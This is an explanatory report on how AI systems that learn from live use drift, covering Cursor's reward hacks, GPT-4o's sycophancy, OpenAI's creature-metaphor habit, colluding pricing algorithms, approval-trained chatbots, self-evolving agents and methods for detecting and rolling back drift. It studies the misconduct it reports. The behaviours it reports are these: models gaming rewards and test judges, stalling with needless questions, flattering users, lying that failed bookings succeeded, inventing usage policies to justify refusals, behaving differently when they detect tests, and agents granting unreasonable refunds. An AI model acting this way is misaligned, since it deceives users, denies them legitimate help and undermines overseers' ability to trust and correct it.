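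The same training produced two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses for actions such as reading a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Like the imaginary assistant's questions, the broken calls could spread without ever earning a reward. Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples. If valid calls on a hard type of task earn −0.4 on average and each broken call now earns −1, training favors the valid calls.

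In the other hack, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, a real example of the imaginary assistant's habit. Cursor wanted it to ask questions when a prompt was ambiguous, but under the reward "the incentive never reverses", so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor noticed the broken calls, how long either hack lasted or how many people it affected. Because the training data came from live checkpoints, users presumably encountered both behaviours before Cursor corrected them.

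The post treats the hacks as engineering faults. It sometimes credits the model with the idea (Composer "figured out" the broken calls), but it traces the causes to Cursor's data handling and a "quirk in our reward function". It doesn't discuss what Cursor might owe users who got worse service in the meantime. Cursor has since changed owners. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired it by July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

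### OpenAI's GPT-4o (April 2025)

OpenAI trained, tested and decided to launch the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, so this was not unattended learning. However, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later one adds that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

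A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can switch training from favouring honest answers to favouring flattering ones. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main reward, while the flattering answer scores 3 points more on user ratings. With 20 percent of the weight on ratings, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With 30 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, even though neither reward has changed and the main one still has most of the weight.

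The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

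OpenAI took responsibility rather than blaming its users, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It also promised to block future launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article confirms the main story and adds that users in the A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to the new version, a measure that had become important inside the company.

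OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the article's reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the launch. If so, OpenAI had a more specific warning before it released the update than it later described.

OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those included the March version to which the company had just returned. OpenAI kept that version partly to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Restoring an earlier version removes only the drift that came after it. ChatGPT's behaviour that spring and summer later became the subject of lawsuits.

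OpenAI could have expected users to approve of flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival developer, in which models of human preferences often scored convincing sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### OpenAI's goblins (2025–2026)

A stranger case became public in April 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

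OpenAI traced the models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could select. The models had not learned the habit from users' ratings. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

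The reward applied only when Nerdy was switched on, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. This spread is possible because the model uses the same parameters in both cases. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. Answers from one round of training can become examples for the next, so a habit can continue after the reward that started it has ended.

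People noticed the habit before it showed up in the metrics. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check that followed. The increase did not look alarming at the time. OpenAI connected the habit to the Nerdy personality only a few months later, after it became more obvious in GPT-5.4. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training and still showed the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI acknowledged that it had caused the problem: "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

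The goblin habit did little harm. But even with its resources, OpenAI took months to connect this visible habit to one of its own rewards, and in that time it began training another model on affected data.

### Do real users make reward hacks harder to get away with?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live use, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

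The point about definitions is true but doesn't protect users, because reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what they want. Protection depends on whether users' dissatisfaction affects the reward, or at least reaches someone who can change it. In the cases Cursor reported, it did not affect the reward. Users probably disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor discarded those examples. Users who got a needless question had no code to reject. Cursor's staff found the problem by monitoring the editing rate.

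Cursor's claims about simulations are better supported. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a piece of third-party software. No user was present to object, and Cursor relied on automated monitoring to find the workarounds.

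Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks that earn more reward in the fake one. Some hacks may therefore never appear in real use. This also weakens Cursor's safeguards, because the model may behave differently in the tests before each release than in real use.

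GPT-4o is the best evidence against Cursor's claim. Real users preferred the sycophantic version when they tried it, and user ratings and A/B results helped cause the problem. Other users exposed it only after the full release, when their public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. The complaints had limited effect, since OpenAI went back to a version that was also too sycophantic.

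Cursor's claim is plausible for faults that users quickly recognise and dislike, such as code that doesn't run, provided the developer counts those faults. When users like a fault, learning from them makes the fault worse.

### Who noticed, who could act and who told the story

People found each of the documented faults through something other than a drop in reward, such as public tweets, the editing rate, the tone of an answer or a count of goblins. This fits the proof by Moya and colleagues that no one can use a training record alone to tell correct answers from wrong ones that the checker accepts.

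In every case the developer also ran the product and could correct it. Microsoft switched Tay off, Cursor rewrote its reward, and OpenAI restored an older checkpoint. No separate operator had to defend its own settings, and only Microsoft blamed its users. These cases are little help in judging a dispute in which a customer controls the learning. That could change. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, whose staff would supply the training signal.

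Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Cursor's posts also promote its products, and they describe hacks it had already dealt with. The published accounts do not include the full reward functions, logs or checkpoints that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis. Companies may miss drift or choose not to report it, so a handful of published cases cannot show how common the problem is. Of the recent cases here, only the GPT-4o episode received a detailed outside investigation. The investigation's findings were less flattering than OpenAI's account, both on what testers had noticed before the launch and on how sound the restored version was.

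## What do controlled experiments show about drift?

Experimenters can measure how training changed a system because they keep a copy from before the training and give both versions the same tests. A company that finds a fault in a live product can rarely tell what the product would have done without learning from its users. Experimenters also choose the reward, so they know what they trained the system to do. The experiments are less realistic, though, since most of the "users" are other language models and the markets are simulations. The results range from severe drift to almost none, and much of the difference depends on what the experimenters rewarded.

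### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Competition authorities usually act against firms that explicitly agree on prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether pricing programs could get the same result without an agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one cell for each combination of situation and action. The number in the cell, Q, estimates the total profit that will follow from that action, with later profits counting for less. After each action, the program updates the cell it has just used:

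new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 5. If the action earns 0.3 and the best cell in the next situation holds 6, the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15. The program chooses prices at random at first and gradually shifts to the price with the highest Q.

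In the main experiment, two programs sold competing products. In each round, both simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the two prices from the previous round. Each program therefore had 225 possible situations to learn about, and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, generally stopping a session once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

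They measured the outcome as

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the two firms earn as much as a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, the gain was between 70 and 90 percent. It was 85 percent in the setting they studied most closely.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. To test this, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, and the program that had undercut it lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. Undercutting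 was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Without memory, the programs could not punish each other, and most of the profit gain disappeared. The gain also fell to 16 percent when the discount factor δ was 0.35, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the wide gaps between the prices they could choose.

Both programs had the right reward, since each firm wanted profit. The behaviour came from two learning systems adapting to each other, so a developer testing one program against a fixed rival could miss it. Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The gain was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

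The main doubt is about how slowly the programs learned. At mid-range settings, learning took about 850,000 rounds, or roughly eight years at five minutes a round, though profits started rising much earlier. The results also depended on the partners the programs had trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. All the programs used the same learning method, which may make coordination easier than it would be between real competitors.

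Evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, the study used adoption at the headquarters level to predict adoption at each station and isolate the software's effect.

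In a 2021 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted it. In an earlier working paper, they estimated that rise at 28 percent of the margin, which is a small part of the pump price. If the software merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened. But the researchers could not see inside the software, so they could not check whether it used reinforcement learning or punished price cuts as the simulated programs did.

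### Chatbots trained on approval

A thumbs-up is a much less accurate reward than a firm's profit. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it on the approval of users simulated by other language models. In each round they collected conversations with the current version, picked out those with especially high or low ratings, and trained the model towards the high-rated ones and away from the low-rated ones.

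The researchers chose four situations where they expected trouble: a user wanted support for a harmful habit, tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. It also told people that their failed bookings had gone through, since users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool fail. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

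In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the harmful-habit scenario with only a minority of users rewarding bad behaviour. Even when these users made up 2 percent of the total, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else sound advice. The susceptible users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

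A small minority can have this effect because the model is rewarded for each conversation separately. If it can distinguish the two groups, it can limit the harmful behaviour to susceptible users, and the 98 percent who would object never see it. This also makes the behaviour hard to find. Someone who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

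The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on the standard tests. Having a separate model discard harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

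The experiment's weak point is its simulated feedback. In one of the four situations, users who took the harmful advice then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. The researchers call this setup unrealistic but say their argument needs only a few real users who reward bad advice. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how many such users there are or what they reward.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

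*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied approval in a competitive setting. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, and 20 simulated people each picked one. The researchers trained the model on the winner and discarded the loser, which amounts to a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers prompted the models to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged false or harmful content.

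The most quoted result is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, alongside a 7.5-point gain in win rate over the untrained model. False posts rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of the 1,024 test posts, or from about 17 to 49. The table shows how the text-feedback results varied by model and audience. The first audience was described by short biographies, and the second only by demographic details such as age and income.

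| Behaviour | Model | Before and after, first audience | Relative change, first audience | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% | +77.4% |
| False social media posts | Llama | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% | −3.4% |
| False product claims | Llama | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% | +46.7% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% | +7.9% |
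| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69% → 29.87% | +11.9% | +21.7% |

Some of the headline figures are weaker than they look. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the paper's tables show that these come from two different training methods. The 14 percent rise amounts to about three extra deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate of deception for the trained and untrained models. For elections, the abstract combines one model's gain in votes with another model's rise in disinformation.

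Populist rhetoric rose most consistently, increasing for both models and both audiences, although whether populism counts as misalignment is debatable. False product claims also rose in every comparison, but often by less than the variation between checks. Election disinformation did not change with the second audience when averaged over models and training methods.

El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), a gain close to the one with simulated customers. So training on simulated customers can make a model more persuasive to real ones. Participants were not asked to check the descriptions, so the test does not show whether people would still prefer a description after learning that its claims were false.

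### Agents that change their weights, memory or tools

An AI agent is a model that acts through software, for example by running code or browsing the web. Some agents use their own experience to improve. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases where this goes wrong. It distinguishes changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). Only a change to the weights makes an agent self-learning in the narrow sense.

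To test drift in a model's weights, Shao and colleagues used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and earns a reward when a computer confirms the answer. The training data contained nothing openly harmful, yet over 200 training steps the models gave fewer and fewer safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its level before Absolute-Zero training. Absolute-Zero starts from base models, which haven't been through the training that turns a model into a careful assistant, so these models had less safety training to lose than a finished product. They also tested a computer-use agent that had been through more training. After learning from its own failures, it stopped refusing some harmful instructions and stopped avoiding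 phishing sites.

Memory had a large effect on one coding agent without any change to its weights. The agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, wrote down strategies while working on 50 ordinary programming problems. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4 percent, and produced successful malicious code in 20.6 percent of cases, up from 0.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its notes only as reference material raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

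Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed at round 60. The decline in Absolute-Zero had no comparable turning point.

Changing the workflow also did harm, though less obviously. Software that optimised an agent for coding changed its workflow so that it wrote three answers and combined them. The share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a malware request is often the most dangerous.

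The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Across 25 tasks designed to expose security flaws, agents that built and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. That is a serious hazard, but no figure is given for the same agents before they had built any tools.

Later work supports the memory result. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents built on seven language models as they accumulated experience on web tasks. The success rate of attacks on them rose over time or stayed elevated, and no model returned to its starting level of safety. The agents had received no harmful instructions while learning.

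### Experiments in which drift was small

Reinforcement learning does not always damage safety. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, using rewards from an automatic checker. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour that the training had not targeted, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. For comparison, they trained the same models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

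With reinforcement learning, the scores changed by 1.53 percentage points on average, compared with 4.96 with fine-tuning. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 47 stayed within 5 points of the original by a statistical test, and only 3 clearly moved, all in the largest model. Two of these were improvements, while in the third the model answered more questions about things that don't exist. The scores stayed close to the original throughout training, not only at the end.

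The drift may be small partly because the reinforcement learning, as Elcock and colleagues describe it, included a penalty for moving away from the original model. When they added such a penalty to fine-tuning, drift at the highest setting fell by about half, from 4.68 to 2.29 points on the two models they tested. The penalty reduced helpful changes as well as harmful ones.

When a model learns to cheat the checker that grades it, the cheating can spread to related behaviour without changing the model's score on a general test of misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined models that had learned to hack their rewards, including a version of o3-mini that cheated on programming tests. These models showed no misalignment on the paper's main test, scoring 0 percent. But on a separate test of deception about tool use, the cheating o3-mini became more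 deceptive as training went on, while a comparison model became less so. Elcock and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that exploitable rewards can lead to broader misalignment.

Learning from users can also improve a model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message in place of a rating. If someone replies "that's the wrong file", the model reconsiders its earlier answer in light of the reply, and training shifts the original answer towards what the model would now have written. Training on raw conversations with real users improved general alignment and instruction-following. A written complaint carries more information than a thumbs-down, which may help explain why these results differ from those of Williams and colleagues. But the method cannot distinguish honest corrections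 from attempts to corrupt the model, and according to the paper, users could steer a continually updated model towards unsafe behaviour.

A model's language can drift even when the checker is correct. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on checkable answers permits unlimited drift in how a model writes, while supervised fine-tuning keeps it within a fixed bound. If the checker scores only the final answer, training does not reward the model for keeping its reasoning readable. This proof and the little drift that Elcock and colleagues found can both hold, because they measured what models did on particular tasks after particular training runs, while the proof concerns how far the wording could move in principle. The paper also proves that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can reach, and suggests that the drift is a side effect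 of discovering new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. If so, Elcock and colleagues may have found little drift partly because their models could already do much of the mathematics and programming.

Supervised fine-tuning can also be made safer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that the training examples producing the largest gradients damaged safety most, even when all the data were harmless, and that leaving those examples out preserved much more of the model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that methods designed to stop a network forgetting old tasks also kept its safety training largely intact. Neither result has been shown to hold for a product that learns by reinforcement from its users.

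### From simulated users to products

The approval experiments show that training can make a harmful behaviour more common if users reward it, but not that real users do reward it, because the experimenters designed the simulated users. There is good evidence that real people reward flattery, since user ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. There is much less evidence that they reward a model for encouraging drug use or inventing casualty figures. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check facts and punish a false claim later, and that a simulated audience may favour text simply because it resembles its own style.

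The percentages are even less likely than the direction of change to apply to other systems. The fall in refusals from 99.4 to 54.4 percent was measured in one agent, with one set of notes and one collection of malicious requests. Drift could be smaller in a product if it combines several rewards, or if its developer tests each checkpoint and watches for complaints. But a product may also learn for far longer than any of these experiments lasted, and from people trying to exploit it, which could make drift larger.

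Reassuring results need the same caution. Elcock and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and no users, so a developer could reasonably cite their results for a model that learns mathematics, but not for one that learns from users' thumbs-up ratings.

A developer could settle much of this by running a frozen copy of its product alongside the learning one, assigning users to them at random, and comparing the two on outcomes that don't affect the reward. Cursor and OpenAI already run A/B tests, but their published results mostly concern things close to what they were optimising. For a chatbot, it would be better to compare how often each copy gives bad advice to the users most likely to welcome it.

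## Can drift be limited, detected and traced?

Developers can limit drift before each update, test for it before release and undo much of it afterwards. In a busy product they can notice changes in common behaviours within minutes, but confirming a change in a rare behaviour may take tens of thousands of uses. Tracing a learned behaviour to particular users' feedback is still mostly a research problem.

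### Limits on each update

The most familiar way to limit drift is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as "a last-resort hedge", because it restricts how far a faulty reward can push the policy but does not correct the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left the penalty out after finding that it did not improve their results. Ackermann and colleagues did better with a different method, which steers training away from regions where a small change in the parameters sharply alters the reward. The reward model was more accurate in flatter regions, and the method stopped a model from gaming the judge that graded its math answers.

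Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from the reward. Training raises the reward while keeping average harm below a limit, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding that limit. If a developer instead subtracts harm from the reward in a system rewarded for clicks, enough extra clicks can outweigh the harm.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on data that they kept out of training. They calculate

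upper bound = average cost + t × s / √m

where m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.65 for 95 percent confidence. The new model passes only if the bound is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.05 and s is 1. With 1,000 answers the bound is just above 0, so the model fails. With 2,000 answers and the same average it is about −0.01, and the model passes. If a model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old one.

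The guarantee covers only the average harm estimated by another model on prompts like those in the test. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that a related method also enforces safety only on average, not for each response. A model can therefore pass even if a few of its answers are terrible. The risk of releasing an unsafe model also builds up over repeated updates. If each unsafe update has up to a 5 percent chance of passing, a developer should expect up to one unsafe release in every 20 updates.

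### Rules outside the model

Software around the model can block an action whatever the model has learned. If a payment system rejects every refund above €100 that lacks a manager's approval, an agent that has learned to grant refunds too freely still can't issue one. The rule sits outside the model's parameters, so training can't change it. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model. They also report a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people.

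These rules work only for actions that software can recognise. A payment filter will not stop flattery, and an agent that cannot issue a €150 refund may issue two €75 refunds instead. The developer also has to decide what reward to give a blocked action. Dropping blocked attempts from the training data would repeat Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls.

In robotics, a separate recovery policy can take over when predicted risk becomes high. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), some safety layers can enforce limits during both learning and use, but their guarantees depend on how accurately a simplified model represents the real situation. An accurate model is hard to achieve when a robot has to grip and push things.

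### How many uses does it take to notice a change?

Suppose a customer-service agent wrongly closes an account in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and an update raises this to 2 in 1,000. The number of wrongful closures in 1,000 uses would be weak evidence of which version is running. The developer would expect one from the old version and two from the new one, but the old version has a 26 percent chance of producing two or more, and the new one has a 41 percent chance of producing one or none.

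After 10,000 uses, the expected count is 10 at the old rate and 20 at the doubled rate. A developer who raises the alarm at 16 or more would have about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed, and about an 84 percent chance of catching the change if it had doubled. Detecting a doubling therefore takes roughly 10,000 uses, provided the developer already knows the old rate.

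If the developer has to measure both rates, the number of uses needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.645 allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of catching the change. For 0.001 and 0.002, n is about 18,500. A rise to only 1.5 in 1,000 would need about 62,000 uses of each version. If the harm doubled from one in a million to two in a million, the figure would be 18.5 million.

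Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it reaches 10,000 in about two seconds. A firm with 100 uses a day would take more than three months to reach the same number.

These figures assume that someone recognises every wrongful closure. If an automatic detector instead catches half of them and also flags 1 percent of harmless uses, the doubling raises the share of flagged uses only from 1.05 to 1.10 percent. The developer then needs about 270,000 uses to notice the doubling, even if it knows the old rate.

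Frequent updates lead to frequent false alarms. With a new checkpoint every five hours and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the developer would investigate a non-existent fault about every four days. A stricter threshold could limit false alarms to about one a year, but it would more than double the number of uses needed to detect a real fault.

The agent's results also vary with what users ask. A rise in closures might mean that the agent has changed, or that more customers are writing in about fraud. An A/B test of the old and new versions separates the two explanations.

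### Testing whether two versions differ

A permutation test can show that a model has changed without anyone having to define harm. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" to a language model ten times on each of two dates. Each time, they record the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its most likely first words or word fragments. They average these for each date and measure the distance between the averages. Then they shuffle the 20 results into two random groups many times, measuring the distance each time. If only 1 percent of shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

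The test needs many samples because even an unchanged model's probabilities vary from one request to the next. Chauvin and colleagues explain that other requests in the same batch affect the calculation, and that successive requests may go to different processors. Despite this noise, the test could detect a single step of additional training. Running it hourly on GPT-4.1 would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

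An operator could use this test to check whether a supposedly locked model had changed. It is less useful for a self-learning system, because every update should register as a change. The test also cannot identify the cause of a change. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which checks models that customers rent online, notes that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended it.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out what has changed between two versions of a model. Both versions receive the same prompts, and a third model describes how their responses differ. Another model then tries to use that description to tell the versions apart on new prompts, without knowing which is which. A statistical correction limits the share of false findings. When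 the researchers secretly gave one version any of 36 personas, the method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other topics. However, it will miss any change that the prompts don't bring out.

### Tests before release

A test suite can only measure what its questions cover. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a broader check. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts unwanted behaviours in the new answers.

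OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often its GPT-5 models would show certain behaviours after release. The predictions were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates it later saw in use, though a few were much further out. The method would also have revealed before release that a model was using its browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, a habit called "calculator hacking". GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and nearly all of the conventional tests. This partly answers the worry that a model will behave well only when it recognises a test.

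OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The method also replays messages users wrote to an older model, so it misses any habits they develop in response to the new one.

Other methods extrapolate to rarer events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicted behaviour across up to 1,000 times more queries than were tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, and estimated the rate of such answers with 5 percent of the samples that simple counting requires. Both methods help with harms that the developer has already thought to look for.

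A model can also learn to score well on a test without doing the task. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, one model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare its own refusal appropriate. It beat an established Google model about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, which is marked by another language model, so a developer who relied on that score would have released a model that refused to write.

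Comparing each checkpoint only with the last one can miss a gradual decline. If a test cannot detect a drop of less than half a percentage point, 20 such drops can add up to almost 10 points, and a loop that updates the model every five hours could produce them in about four days. Developers therefore also need to compare each checkpoint with a fixed earlier version. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) proposes a standard set of 15 prompts for tracking an agent's character across versions, but its results are preliminary and mostly compare different personas.

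### Staged release, rollback and freezing

In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. Keeping the group small limits the harm the version can do, but also how much evidence the developer can collect. If a system is used 100,000 times a day and the new version handles 1 percent of those uses, the company needs ten days to observe 10,000 uses of it. A training loop that makes a checkpoint every five hours would produce 48 more in that time. A developer who wants evidence about rare harms from each version has to run the loop more slowly.

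Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how a staged release can miss a fault. In August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8 percent of requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong servers. A routine change late that month made the error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests. Anthropic had tests and small trial groups, but the tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. These were infrastructure bugs rather than changes the model had learned from users. Gradual drift in a model's weights could be even harder to notice, because it may not begin on a single date.

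After release, the most useful measurements are ones that the reward leaves out, such as Composer's editing rate.

A developer can roll a model back to an earlier checkpoint without fully explaining the fault. Anthropic reversed one change on a Claude model even though it had been unable to reproduce the suspected bug on that model. But rollback removes useful learning along with harmful learning, and the developer has to know which checkpoint came before the problem. Rollback also leaves in place the agent's stored memories, users' new habits and any data already collected for the next model.

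Freezing the weights stops the learning but keeps the current version running, which helps with diagnosis. If behaviour still changes, the cause must be something else, such as users' requests, stored memory or the surrounding software. But a system frozen for long becomes outdated.

### What version records and replay can prove

Good records include the checkpoint that produced each answer, along with its instructions, settings, memory and available tools. For each update, they include the training data, the reward code and the rewards given. Investigators could use these records to settle some disputes quickly, for example by checking whether a developer's code gave unanswered questions a reward of zero, or whether an operator had changed a setting the day before an accident.

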